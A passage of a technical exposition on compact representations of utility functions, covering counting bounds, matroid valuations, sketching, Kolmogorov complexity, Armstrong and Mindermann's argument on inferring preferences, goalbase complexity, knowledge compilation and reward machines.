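Qiu and colleagues add that "succinct" has no clear meaning for a single valuation, because what can be represented depends on the communication protocol. For any one function, we could choose a protocol that names it "0".

Many familiar assumptions still allow too many utility functions for any language to write them all compactly. One is monotonicity, the assumption that adding items never lowers a bundle's value. Twenty items form 184,756 different bundles of exactly ten. If all smaller bundles are worth 0 and all larger ones are worth 1, each ten-item bundle can be worth either 0 or 1 without violating monotonicity. There are therefore at least 2^184,756 monotone functions on twenty items.

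Requiring diminishing returns, or submodularity, doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a bundle is worth one point per item if it has fewer than ten items, and 10 points if it has more than ten. Each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly ten can be worth either 9.5 or 10. The first nine items then add 1 each, the tenth adds 1 or 0.5, the eleventh adds 0 or 0.5, and later ones add nothing. Whichever values we choose, an item never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, so there are also at least 2^184,756 submodular functions.

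### Matroids and gross substitutes

Gross substitutes valuations are a narrower class, important in auction theory. A bidder has such a valuation if raising the prices of some items never makes the bidder give up an item whose price stayed the same. *The Finite Matroid-Based Valuation Conjecture is False* (2019) describes them as an algorithmically tractable subclass of submodular functions, so one might expect some language to express them compactly.

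Matroids show that no language can write every gross substitutes function compactly. A matroid singles out some sets of items as independent. The empty set is independent, every subset of an independent set is independent, and if one independent set is smaller than another, some item found only in the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another independent set. *Are Gross Substitutes a Substitute for Submodular Valuations?* (2021) defines a matroid's rank function as giving each bundle the size of the largest independent set it contains. For example, min(2, |X|) is the rank function of the matroid in which all sets of at most two items are independent. All matroid rank functions are gross substitutes, as *On complete classes of valuated matroids* (2021) notes, so it is enough to count matroids.

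To adapt the construction for submodular functions, we start with min(10, |X|) over twenty items and lower the value of some ten-item bundles from 10 to 9. The result is a matroid rank function as long as no two lowered bundles differ by a swap of one item. If two did, they would share nine items, and neither of the other two items would add anything to those nine on its own, but both together would add a point, which would violate submodularity.

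To find many bundles that are safe to lower, we number the items from 1 to 20, add up the numbers in each ten-item bundle, and take the remainder after dividing the sum by 20. Swapping one item for another always changes the remainder, so bundles with the same remainder never differ by one swap. There are 20 possible remainders and 184,756 bundles, so at least 9,238 bundles share the same remainder. We can lower any selection of these bundles, which gives at least 2^9,238 matroids.

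The logarithm of the number of matroids on n items is at least 1/n times the number of bundles of size n/2. *Counting matroids in minor-closed classes* (2013) credits this bound to Donald Knuth. *On the number of matroids* (2012) proves that for large n the logarithm is at most about twice Knuth's bound.

The table gives the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions in several classes. Even the best possible language needs about that many bits for the function in each class that takes the most bits to write. Values and weights have 32 bits unless the table gives a different range.

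| Class | 20 items | 40 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| one price for one desired set | 52 | 72 |
| a value for each item | 640 | 1,280 |
| 2-additive | 6,752 | 26,272 |
| matroid rank functions | at least 9,238 | at least 3.4 billion |
| submodular, as constructed above | at least 184,756 | at least 138 billion |
| all functions with values 0 and 1 | 1,048,576 | 1.1 trillion |

For twenty items, the lower bound for matroids is only 9,238 bits, little more than a kilobyte. For forty items, it is over 400 megabytes, while a 2-additive function still fits in about three kilobytes.

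Economists have also tried to build all gross substitutes valuations from simpler ones. *On complete classes of valuated matroids* describes a conjecture by Ostrovsky and Paes Leme that they can all be built from weighted matroid rank functions by repeatedly applying two operations, merging valuations and endowing a bidder with items in advance. *The Finite Matroid-Based Valuation Conjecture is False* refutes a version that limits how many items the starting matroids may have. Even if such a construction produced every gross substitutes valuation, it would not be a compact bidding language, because there are too many starting matroids to give each a short description.

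### What approximation recovers

The 2^9,238 matroids constructed above are different functions, but each lies within a factor of 10/9 of min(9, |X|), so one short expression approximates them all. The length of an exact expression can therefore be a misleading measure if the user doesn't need exact values.

Badanidiyuru, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *Sketching Valuation Functions*, call g an α-sketch of u if g has a description of polynomial length and

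u(X)/α ≤ g(X) ≤ u(X) for every bundle X.

They consider monotone functions that give the empty bundle zero. How small α can be depends on the class. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the known results are:

| Class | Some sketch achieves | No sketch can guarantee better than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| coverage functions | 1 + ε for any ε > 0 | |
| gross substitutes, submodular | √n | n^(1/3) |
| subadditive | √n | √n |

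**Coverage functions.** With n items, a coverage function can have up to 2^n − 1 different weighted needs. The sketch keeps a random sample of them, favouring those that make up a large share of some single item's value, and adjusts their weights so that the average comes out right. Badanidiyuru and colleagues show that 27n²/ε² draws are enough to keep the error within about ε for every bundle at once, with high probability. For twenty items and an error of about 10%, that is 1,080,000 draws, which is more than the number of possible needs, so the guarantee doesn't make the sketch smaller than the full list. For forty items, it is 4.3 million draws, compared with about a trillion possible needs.

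**Submodular functions.** Here the sketch needs only one number per item, but the approximation is crude. It has the form of a square root of a sum of item values. The reason is geometric:

- List all ways of putting nonnegative prices on the items so that no bundle costs more than it is worth. Each price list is a point in n-dimensional space, and together they form a solid body. For a monotone submodular function, the value of a bundle is the highest total price that any list puts on it.
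- Reflecting the body in every axis makes it symmetric. By a theorem of Fritz John, an ellipsoid fits inside that would cover the whole body if we enlarged it by a factor of √n.
- The highest total price that a point in this ellipsoid puts on a bundle is the square root of a sum with one term per item. So this formula never exceeds the bundle's value and never falls short by more than a factor of √n.

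The function √(|X|/100) is such a sketch of "at least one item" over 100 items. It correctly assigns 1 to the full bundle, but assigns 0.1 instead of 1 to a single item. An auctioneer would learn little from bids that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

For subadditive functions, nothing much better is possible in general, and the proof is again by counting. It uses p² items arranged in a square grid, where p is a prime number, and the graphs of all polynomials of degree at most d, calculated modulo p. Each graph contains p items, one per column, and two different graphs share at most d items. Any selection of graphs defines a function in which a bundle is worth the largest number of items it shares with a graph in the selection. A graph is worth p if it belongs to the selection and at most d if it doesn't. A sketch with a factor below p/d can't serve two different selections, because some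 graph belongs to only one of them.

There are p^(d+1) graphs, so a sketch of this quality needs at least that many bits in the worst case. With p = 101 and d = 5, there are 10,201 items, and approximating every such valuation to within a factor of 20 takes over a trillion bits.

This argument doesn't cover gross substitutes, since the valuations it uses needn't be submodular. Balcan and Harvey (2010), in *Submodular Functions*, had already constructed a family of matroids for that case. The construction has more than polynomially many special bundles, each with about n^(1/3) items. Each bundle's rank can be either high (about n^(1/3)) or low (only slightly more than logarithmic in n), regardless of the ranks of the others. This answered a question economists had asked about bidding languages by showing that gross substitutes have no compact bidding language, even for approximate bids.

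Balcan and Harvey also found that if every single item has rank 1, then for each size k, nearly all bundles of k items have the same rank, up to a factor that depends only on how many exceptions we accept. A sketch that only counts items would therefore be roughly right for most bundles. That is enough to predict the value of a bundle drawn at random, but a bidder may care most about the exceptions.

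### Short descriptions make learning possible

A class with short sketches is also learnable from examples. Suppose a sketch takes 1,000 bits, and we see the values of some random bundles. We go through all 2^1,000 possible sketches and pick one that fits every example. A sketch that is wrong for more than 5% of bundles fits r independent examples with probability below 0.95^r. There are fewer than 2^1,000 such sketches, so after about 14,000 examples, the chance that any of them still fits is below 1%.

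Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove the general version, in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the length of the sketch. They ignore computing time, and searching through 2^1,000 sketches is infeasible. Finding a sketch by asking for values can also be much harder than storing an exact description. Assignment valuations, in which each item can fill one of several roles and the bidder uses the best assignment, have exact descriptions of length about n². Yet finding even a sketch accurate to within a factor much smaller than √n can take exponentially many questions about the values of bundles.

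### Programs as the language

The most permissive way to write a utility function is as a computer program that reads a bundle and outputs its utility. A program can contain a goalbase, an auction bid or a decision diagram, together with instructions for evaluating it. The shortest program for a function, measured in bits, is therefore never much longer than the function's shortest description in any of those languages.

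Programs can also use regularities that the other languages don't capture. For example, suppose the bundles are numbered and the utility of bundle i is the i-th binary digit of π. A short program computes this function, but its table looks random, and there is no obvious reason for a short goalbase to exist. The counting bound still applies because programs are also strings of bits, so almost no function with values 0 and 1 has a program much shorter than its table.

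The length in bits of the shortest program for u in a programming language L is the Kolmogorov complexity of u, written K_L(u). It obviously depends on L, but less than one might expect. A programming language is universal if we can write an interpreter in it for any other programming language. The invariance theorem states that for any two universal languages L and L', there is a constant c such that

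|K_L(u) − K_L'(u)| ≤ c for every utility function u.

The proof is short:

- Write an interpreter for L' in L. This is a program that reads the text of any L' program and carries it out. Suppose it has a bits.
- Take the shortest L' program for u and attach it to the interpreter as data. The result is an L program for u, so K_L(u) ≤ K_L'(u) + a.
- An interpreter for L in L', with b bits, gives K_L'(u) ≤ K_L(u) + b. Let c be the larger of a and b. Neither interpreter depends on u or on the number of variables.

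The proof assumes that a program can read the bits attached to it as raw data, so attaching them adds no length beyond the bits themselves. The theorem is far stronger than equal succinctness, which allows polynomial growth. An exponential gap like the one between cubes and formulas cannot occur between universal languages.

### Why simplicity still depends on the language

Whether a preference counts as simple can still depend on the language, although the complexity of very complex functions hardly does. A typical function with values 0 and 1 over forty variables needs about a trillion bits in every language with an interpreter of ordinary size. But the preferences that people would call simple have short descriptions, and for these the constant can matter more than the description.

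Suppose one utility function takes 300 bits in L and another takes 400, while the interpreters take 5,000 bits. The theorem then allows the second function to be simpler in L'. With only twenty binary variables, every function with values 0 and 1 has a program not much longer than 128 kilobytes, because the program can list the function's values. If the interpreters are longer than that, the theorem doesn't rule out any order of the functions by complexity.

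We can also build a language around a favourite function u. Let the one-bit program "0" denote u, and let "1" followed by any L program mean the same as that program. The new language is universal, u is as simple as possible, and the shortest program for every other function is at most one bit longer than in L. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention a version that also makes every alternative extremely long. They point out that the constant between two languages can be arbitrarily large, and that nobody has settled what makes a language "reasonable".

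Even in a fixed language, no program can compute K_L(u) for every u. If one could, we could write a program that goes through all functions with values 0 and 1, first those of one variable, then those of two, and so on, and outputs the first with complexity above N. Such a function exists because there are infinitely many functions to go through but only finitely many programs of N bits or fewer. Our program consists of a fixed part plus the number N, which takes only about log N bits to write. For large N, the program is therefore much shorter than N bits, which contradicts the function's complexity being above N.

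We can still find upper bounds on the length of the shortest program by finding short programs. But we can't in general prove that a program is the shortest, because a shorter candidate may still be running and we don't know whether it will ever stop. Minimal goalbases are hard to find, but an exhaustive search eventually finds them, because evaluating a goalbase always ends.

### Can simplicity separate preferences from mistakes?

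A person's behaviour depends on both their preferences and their errors. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that one cannot work out what the person wants by looking for the simplest combination of the two, measured by description length, that fits the behaviour. They are writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a computer infers a reward function (a utility function over situations and actions) from someone's behaviour.

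Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases, and it turns any reward function into a policy, a rule that specifies an action in every situation. An observer sees only the policy p(R). They assume the observer knows this policy perfectly, so more observation can't help.

Take the guest with the cherry allergy, and suppose the guest leaves cherries out of the basket except when in a hurry. Very different pairs produce exactly this behaviour:

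| What the guest wants | How the guest chooses |
| --- | --- |
| no cherries | sensibly, but overlooks cherries when in a hurry |
| nothing at all | carries out the observed policy whatever the reward |
| to do exactly what the policy prescribes | takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| to do anything except what the policy prescribes | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |
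| cherries | aims for the opposite of the reward, with the same lapse when in a hurry |

Every reward function fits every policy, because the planner may ignore the reward. If nothing narrows down the reward function, acting on a guess is risky. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that, for any policy a machine adopts, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

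Simplicity is little help in choosing among the pairs, because the three middle rows of the table, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are about as simple as any pair that fits. Applying the planner of the simplest fitting pair to its reward gives the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. Each of them is therefore at most a constant longer than the simplest pair, and Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if this constant is small. The pair in the last row reverses both the reward and the planner of the pair in the first row. This also takes only a few lines, so the two pairs have almost the same complexity.

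Penalizing slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result much. The planner that ignores its reward runs about as fast as the policy itself, so it still scores well. The other degenerate pairs do too, if planners may read the reward function's code instead of only computing its values.

So simplicity doesn't clearly favour the sensible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it counts against that pair, because a realistic account of human error is complicated. For instance, it would have to specify why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are errors, and nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting preferences from behaviour.

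This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument, because a complicated account may still be the shortest one. If people really act on goals and biases, the shortest program for their behaviour might compute each choice from them. Every degenerate pair would then have to contain that program, or one at least as long, so the sensible pair would be slightly simpler. This could be true even though the sensible pair contains information about mistakes that isn't in the policy. Similarly, the shortest program for a long string of digits of π contains a formula for π, which isn't in the digits themselves.

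A further objection is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. A physicist could describe the universe with an empty initial state and a "law" that lists everything that ever happens, and by the same reasoning this would be nearly as short as the best theory. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up by Armstrong, replies that if two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Preferences are different, because someone who wants to help the guest must know whether to bring cherries or leave them out. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong likewise separates attributing preferences to people to predict them from doing so to satisfy them.

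The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because the preference for the sensible pair may come from the choice of language. Reversing both parts adds a few bits, and a common way to turn simplicity into probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the reversal adds ten bits, the sensible pair is about a thousand times as probable. But the constant in the invariance theorem can easily exceed ten bits, so the reversed pair might be shorter in a language whose basic operation is to minimize.

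An observer who asks people what they want still has to assume that statements like "I should have been exercising instead of watching television" are usually sincere and accurate. Speaking is also behaviour, and a planner can explain it in many ways.

Armstrong and Mindermann consider looking inside the agent instead. In their example, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will, or she may want Bob to win and have concluded from his confidence that he probably will. The two calculations use different information, so her algorithm could show which motive she has. This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the algorithm stand for, which is hard to work out when the algorithm is in a human brain.

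People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions, beyond simplicity, about what humans are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that stating a few of these assumptions explicitly would be enough to infer the rest from data.

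## What a short representation costs in computation

A short program can assign utility 1 to every bundle that encodes a solution to some hard puzzle and 0 to all others. This describes the utility function compactly, but finding the best bundle means solving the puzzle. How much computation a language requires depends on the task. The main tasks are evaluating one bundle, comparing two, and finding the best of all 2^n.

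Evaluating an outcome with a goalbase takes polynomial time. We check which goals the outcome satisfies and add up their weights. To compare two outcomes, we evaluate both. But finding the best outcome by evaluating every one takes 2^n evaluations.

### Finding the best outcome of a goalbase

Uckelman and colleagues turn the search for the best outcome into a yes/no problem called MAX-UTIL, in which they ask whether, for a given goalbase and number K, some outcome has a utility of at least K. With a fast method for MAX-UTIL, we could usually find the best outcome quickly too. We could try different values of K to narrow down the highest utility, then fix the variables one at a time, checking each time that this utility is still achievable.

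A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it in polynomial time, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it is in NP. MAX-UTIL is in NP because any outcome with utility at least K proves that the answer is "yes".

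Uckelman and colleagues classify all their languages under summation, with fractions and whole numbers as weights:

| Goals allowed | Weights | MAX-UTIL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| literals | any | easy |
| positive formulas | positive | easy |
| cubes with at most two atoms | positive | NP-complete |
| clauses with at most two atoms | positive | NP-complete |
| positive cubes with at most two atoms | any | NP-complete |
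| positive clauses with at most two atoms | any | NP-complete |

The problem is also NP-complete for every language that contains one of the last four. With general formulas, even a single goal (A, 1) makes the problem hard, because some outcome reaches utility 1 exactly when A can be true. Uckelman and colleagues therefore show that the problem stays hard even if each goal can be true on its own.

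If every goal is a literal, we can find a best bundle by deciding each variable separately. For example, if the goals are (p, 3) and (not p, 5), p should be false. If the goals are positive formulas with positive weights, the full bundle satisfies all of them, so it is among the best.

That answer doesn't help an auctioneer, since the bidders can't all have everything. Suppose there is a list of pairs of items, and two bidders each get a point for every pair from which they own at least one item. Each bidder's own MAX-UTIL problem is trivial, because owning every item earns every point. But a pair yields two points if the bidders split it and one if the same bidder gets both items. To maximize the total, the auctioneer has to split as many pairs as possible, which is an NP-hard problem known as maximum cut.

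### A reduction with three variables

To prove that MAX-UTIL is hard, Uckelman and colleagues start from maximum 2-satisfiability (MAX 2-SAT), the problem of deciding whether at least K clauses from a list can be true together, where each clause has at most two literals. This problem is NP-complete, although there is a fast way to check whether *all* the clauses can be true together.

If the language allows clauses, each one simply becomes a goal with weight 1. For positive cubes, each clause turns into a few goals whose weights add up to 1 when the clause is true and to 0 when it is false. Here is an example with three clauses:

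| Clause | Goals |
| --- | --- |
| p or q | (p, 1), (q, 1), (p and q, −1) |
| not p or r | (true, 1), (p, −1), (p and r, 1) |
| not q or not r | (true, 1), (q and r, −1) |

Merging the goals gives

(true, 2), (q, 1), (p and q, −1), (p and r, 1), (q and r, −1).

The utility of an outcome is now the number of true clauses. The bundles {q} and {p, r} are worth 3, and the other six are worth 2. The same translation works for any list of clauses, so a fast method for MAX-UTIL with two-atom positive cubes would also solve MAX 2-SAT. If the language doesn't include "true", we can drop that goal and lower K by 2.

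The example includes both pairs of items that are worth more together than separately and pairs that are worth less. The problem can be much easier without this mixture. If no pair has a negative weight, the function is supermodular, and its best outcome can be found in polynomial time even if single items have negative weights. The classification applies to whole languages, and many goalbases in a hard language are still easy to optimize.

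Uckelman tried allowing at most one unnegated atom in each clause, as in "not p or q", a restriction that often makes logical problems easier. MAX-UTIL remains NP-complete for such clauses, even when each has only two atoms and all weights are positive.

Uckelman also shows directly why giving up negation doesn't help if negative weights are available. Take the goal (p and not q, 4). We can introduce a new atom q' for "not q" and write

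(p and q', 4), (q, 5), (q', 5), (q and q', −15).

The weights of 5 make it worthwhile to have q or q', but the penalty makes it a mistake to have both. The best outcome is {p, q'}, which corresponds to having p without q.

If a bundle is worth the largest weight among its satisfied goals instead of their sum, MAX-UTIL takes linear time, as long as every goal is satisfiable. We only have to check whether some goal has a weight of at least K. If that goal is a cube, we can also read a suitable bundle from its literals. If it is a general formula, finding a bundle that satisfies it is probably still hard, even when we know that one exists.

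### When one bundle is already hard to evaluate

To evaluate an OR bid, we have to choose the most valuable set of atomic bids that don't overlap. Consider five items and the bids

({a, b}, 1) OR ({b, c}, 1) OR ({c, d}, 1) OR ({d, e}, 1) OR ({e, a}, 1).

The full bundle is worth 2, because accepting three bids would take six items. In general, we can take any network, treat its links as items, and add a bid of 1 for each point on all the links that touch it. Two bids overlap exactly when a link joins their points. The full bundle is therefore worth the largest number of points with no links between them, which is NP-hard to compute.

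Comparing two bundles is also hard. If we add an item z and an atomic bid of K for it alone, then all the links together are worth at least as much as z exactly when they are worth at least K. But finding a best bundle is trivial, since the full bundle is always one.

Uckelman and colleagues call the hardness of evaluation a problematic feature of OR. It matters most to a bidder who wants to check what value a bid assigns to a bundle. An auctioneer who receives only OR bids can pool them and choose the best non-overlapping set without calculating what each bidder's bundle is worth. Choosing that set is also NP-hard, but the auctioneer would face similar problems in most other languages.

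CP-nets also make the best outcome easy to find but comparisons hard. If the net is acyclic, we can find the best outcome by going through the variables in order and giving each its preferred value. But Fargier and Mengin report that checking whether one outcome is ranked above another is NP-hard, even for acyclic nets with yes/no variables. This check requires finding a chain of changes for the worse that leads from one outcome to the other, and the same variable may have to change several times. For their richer language, which allows statements about several variables at once, comparison is PSPACE-complete, which is probably harder.

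| Language | Evaluate one outcome | Compare two | Find a best one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weighted literals | easy | easy | easy |
| weighted cubes or clauses | easy | easy | NP-hard |
| OR bids | NP-hard | NP-hard | easy |
| acyclic CP-nets | no numbers | NP-hard | easy |

A recommendation program can often avoid the hard comparison. To show ten flights in a sensible order, it only has to make sure that no flight appears after one that the user likes less. Fargier and Mengin list this as an easy task for acyclic CP-nets. The program can sort the flights by any utility function consistent with the net, since the order of unranked pairs doesn't matter.

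### How the length of the input affects the verdict

MAX-UTIL is NP-complete in most goalbase languages, while searching a table takes time linear in the table's length. A 2-additive function of twenty variables has 1,048,576 outcomes, and going through them all in a full table takes roughly one step per entry. The same function can be written as a goalbase with at most 211 goals, so the same search takes thousands of steps per goal.

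If we required 2^n zeros after every goalbase with n variables, MAX-UTIL could be solved in time polynomial in the length of the input by trying every outcome. This is only because the input would be longer, and finding the answer would still take just as long.

The notation for numbers has a similar effect. Suppose there are 100 items with whole-number values from 1 to 1,000, and we want to know whether some bundle is worth exactly K. We can go through the items one by one, keeping a list of all the totals reachable so far. No total exceeds 100,000, so this takes about ten million steps. If we write the values in unary, with one stroke per point, the input can be 100,000 strokes long, and the method runs in time polynomial in the input length. In binary, ten bits per value are enough, so the input has only 1,000 bits. The method is then no longer polynomial in general, because each extra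 bit per value can double the length of the list. The problem is NP-complete when the values are written in binary.

The hardness of MAX-UTIL doesn't come from the notation for numbers, since the reduction from MAX 2-SAT uses only the weights 1 and −1 before merging. It doesn't come from the input being short either. The number of weights in a 2-additive function of n variables grows only like n², reaching at most 5,051 for 100 variables. If P ≠ NP, no method can find the best outcome in polynomial time, even when time is measured against n. A table wouldn't help, because for 100 variables it would have about 10^30 entries.

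A short representation can also reduce computation. For 100 items with separate values, we can find the best bundle in 100 steps by taking every item with a positive value. The table for the same function would again have about 10^30 entries.

Some of the hardness remains even with unlimited time to prepare. For a single utility function, we could find the best outcome once and store it in n bits. But the question may change, for example because some items have sold out. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) cites a classical result that no method can convert every logical formula into a data structure of polynomial size from which we can quickly determine which clauses follow from the formula, unless the hierarchy of complexity classes above NP collapses.

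The same limit applies to utility functions, and we can prove it with switches like those in the proof about distance-based goals. We give every possible three-literal clause its own switch and write the goal "the switch is off, or the clause is true" with weight 1. For any setting of the switches, the best outcome satisfies all goals exactly when the switched-on clauses can be true together. A short data structure that let us find this best outcome quickly would therefore again let us solve every 3-SAT problem of that size quickly.

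### Choosing a language by what it has to do

Knowledge compilation means translating information once, perhaps slowly, into a language in which we can then answer many questions quickly. Darwiche and Marquis compare more than a dozen languages for logical formulas, which we can regard as utility functions with values 0 and 1. They compare how succinct the languages are and which operations each supports in polynomial time. The operations are eight queries, such as counting the outcomes that make a formula true, and eight transformations, such as fixing some variables or joining two formulas with "and".

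The formula for the paired variables shows what these languages exploit:

(x1 or x2) and (x3 or x4) and … and (x19 or x20).

The parts joined by "and" share no variables, so we can check whether the whole formula can be true by checking each part separately. This would fail for "p and not p", where the parts share p and each can be true on its own, but both can't be true together.

We can count the outcomes that make the formula true by splitting "x1 or x2", as before, into "x1", which covers two combinations of x1 and x2, and "x2 and not x1", which covers one. These never overlap, so three combinations make "x1 or x2" true. The same count holds for each of the ten pairs, so the whole formula is true in 3^10 = 59,049 outcomes.

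Darwiche and Marquis turn these two properties into requirements for whole languages. The table adds one requirement at a time:

| Requirement | Queries that become fast |
| --- | --- |
| parts joined by "and" share no variables | whether the formula can be true, which clauses follow from it |
| parts joined by "or" are never true together | whether it is always true, how many outcomes make it true |
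| the formula is a decision diagram with a fixed variable order | whether two formulas are equivalent, whether one follows from the other |

Each of these steps makes the language less succinct, if the hierarchy above NP doesn't collapse. But a less succinct language doesn't always support more queries. Lists of cubes joined by "or" satisfy the first requirement and are less succinct than the language defined by it, yet this larger language supports every query on the map that they do.

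Darwiche and Marquis recommend first listing the operations an application needs, then choosing the most succinct language that supports all of them in polynomial time. Suppose a shop lets customers configure a product one feature at a time and always shows the best way to complete it. The program must repeatedly find the best outcome with some variables fixed. A decision diagram that adds numbers along its edges works here because one pass from bottom to top finds the best total below each node.

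If the shop also wants to show how many configurations reach a given utility, this language is no longer suitable, because counting them is hard even when each feature adds its own value. An algebraic decision diagram, which stores its utilities at the leaves, makes counting easy. But it can be exponentially larger, as it is for features worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

The need to update a representation can also affect which one we choose. In a goalbase, we can change the value of a wish by editing one weight, while the same change may require rebuilding a diagram. Huang and Darwiche (2007), in *The Language of Search*, point out that placing extra requirements on a representation generally makes queries faster but can make transformations harder, because the result has to meet the same requirements.

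The map describes worst cases, so it can be too pessimistic about a particular function. I would treat its recommendation as a default. There is no reason to avoid a less succinct language if it represents the functions at hand compactly.

### What people can read and report

Darwiche and Marquis distinguish languages that people can read and write with some ease from languages meant for computation. They note that the most powerful languages for computation are unsuitable for people. This is less of a problem if people write their wishes as formulas and a program compiles them into such a language.

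Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, tested how well people understood logical explanations of an agent's decisions in highway driving, emergency triage and a game called chopsticks. The subject matter, the size of the formula and negated connectives all significantly affected comprehension. The formal properties that researchers usually associate with readability predicted comprehension poorly. Replacing general formulas with positive ones may therefore not help readers, since it removes the negations but can make the formulas far longer.

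Even among equivalent formulas, the shortest isn't always the clearest. In *Is Shortest Always Best?*, Calò, Levy and colleagues (2023) used a program to find the shortest equivalents of 1,092 formulas from a logic course corpus. It shortened 680 of them, and the average length fell from 7.1 to 5.5 symbols. Other programs then translated a sample into English, and 42 people rated the sentences. Shortening often improved the ratings, but Calò and colleagues conclude that it may not be the best strategy. For instance, a special symbol for "not both" shortens "not p or not q", but English has no equally convenient word for it. The raters also agreed only weakly, and they judged sentences, so the results are limited evidence about how easy the formulas themselves are to read.

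Reporting preferences is a different skill from reading them. Uckelman and colleagues call ease of elicitation an important property of a language but don't study it. As a rough estimate, at ten seconds per number, a 2-additive function of twenty items takes up to 35 minutes to report, while separate item values take just over three.

Course allocation provides better evidence. Course Match, a system for assigning university courses, lets students give each course a value and adjust the value of pairs, so its language is essentially that of positive cubes with at most two atoms. *Can Market Participants Report their Preferences Accurately (Enough)?* (Budish and Kessler, 2022) reports a test of the underlying mechanism before the Wharton School adopted it. The mechanism reduced envy, which suggests that participants reported their preferences accurately enough for it to work. But their mistakes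 did meaningful harm, and they found it harder to report numerical preferences than rankings.

In *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation*, Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) try to correct such mistakes by asking students which of two schedules they prefer, which students find easier than giving numbers. A learning program chooses the questions for each student and works out the numbers from the answers. In simulations based on real data, ten questions per student raised average utility by 7–11% and the utility of the worst-off student by 17–29%.

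## Objectives for an agent that acts over time

An agent that acts over time often has to rank whole histories. If one of two things can happen at each step, there are 2^100 histories of 100 steps, about 1.3 × 10^30, so a table of them is too large to write out, as it is for 100 yes/no variables. If nobody knows in advance when the history will end, the table has no last entry. Unlike fruit baskets, though, histories can contain the same event many times, and it is often worth the same each time.

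### One reward per step

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, relies on this regularity. The usual model is a Markov decision process, a set of states and actions in which the chances for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward function gives each step a number R(s, a, s'), where s is the current state, a the action and s' the next state. The utility of a history is then

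R(first step) + γ · R(second step) + γ² · R(third step) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward function is called Markovian if it doesn't depend on anything before the current step.

The earlier example of evenings out fits this form without discounting. Its four numbers (3, 1 and two zeros) are enough to describe the utility of any number of evenings, assuming the person stayed at home before the first. If we write the same function as a sum of small tables, we need another table for each added evening.

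With many yes/no state variables, the list of states can itself be too long to write out. A factored reward avoids this by applying a goalbase over the state variables at every step. All the results about goalbases also apply to factored rewards.

### Weighted formulas about the past

A Markovian reward can't pay a robot for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it, unless the state includes the request. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove solved this problem in *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996) by attaching weights to formulas about the past. Besides "and", "or" and "not", their formulas use four operators:

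- "previously A" is true if A was true one step ago.
- "once A" is true if A is true now or was true at some earlier step.
- "always A" is true if A has been true at every step so far.
- "A since B" is true if B was true at some step and A has been true at every step after it.

At each step, the agent receives the total weight of the formulas that are true. Without the four operators, this is an ordinary factored reward. With them, we can make the reward for coffee depend on how quickly it arrives:

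- (coffee, and a request one step ago, 5)
- (coffee, and a request one or two steps ago, 3)
- (coffee, and a request one, two or three steps ago, 2)

After a single request, the agent earns 10 points if coffee arrives on the first step, 5 on the second, 2 on the third, and none after that.

Later work mostly uses LTLf (linear temporal logic on finite traces), whose operators "next", "eventually", "always" and "until" look forward from the start of a finite history. For example, "always, if there is a request, then eventually coffee" is true if every request is eventually met with coffee. Every property that LTLf can express has an equivalent formula about the past, and vice versa, as Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2024) recall in *Succinctness issues for LTLf and safety and cosafety fragments of LTL*.

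### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020) describe another language in *Reward Machines*. A reward machine is a finite automaton that emits rewards. It has a finite set of machine states, one of which is the start. One rule determines the next machine state from the current one and the events that have just occurred, and another determines the reward. In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations:

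| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| no coffee yet | robot picks up coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee yet | robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |
| has coffee | robot reaches the office | end | 1 |
| has coffee | robot breaks a decoration | end | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged. A machine with one state can express any Markovian reward, and additional states serve as memory. If the agent treats the environment's state and the machine's state together as one state, the reward is Markovian again, so ordinary learning methods work. However, the number of combined states is the number of environment states multiplied by the number of machine states.

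Users can have a program compile the machine from temporal formulas instead of writing it by hand. *RM-VLM* (2026) starts from a task description in ordinary language.

### A short formula that needs a large machine

Suppose the agent earns a point whenever event a lies exactly k steps from the end of the history so far. As a formula, this is "previously" written k times, followed by a. For k = 2, the reward machine needs four states, which record what happened in the last two steps:

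| a in the last two steps | Reward now | Next state if a happens now | Next state if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | only the later | neither |
| only the earlier | 1 | only the later | neither |
| only the later | 0 | both | only the earlier |
| both | 1 | both | only the earlier |

In general, the machine needs 2^k states. If two records of the last k steps differ at some step, we can continue both histories identically until that step is k steps back. One history then earns a point and the other doesn't, so the two records must have left the machine in different states. For k = 20, the formula has 21 symbols and the machine has 1,048,576 states.

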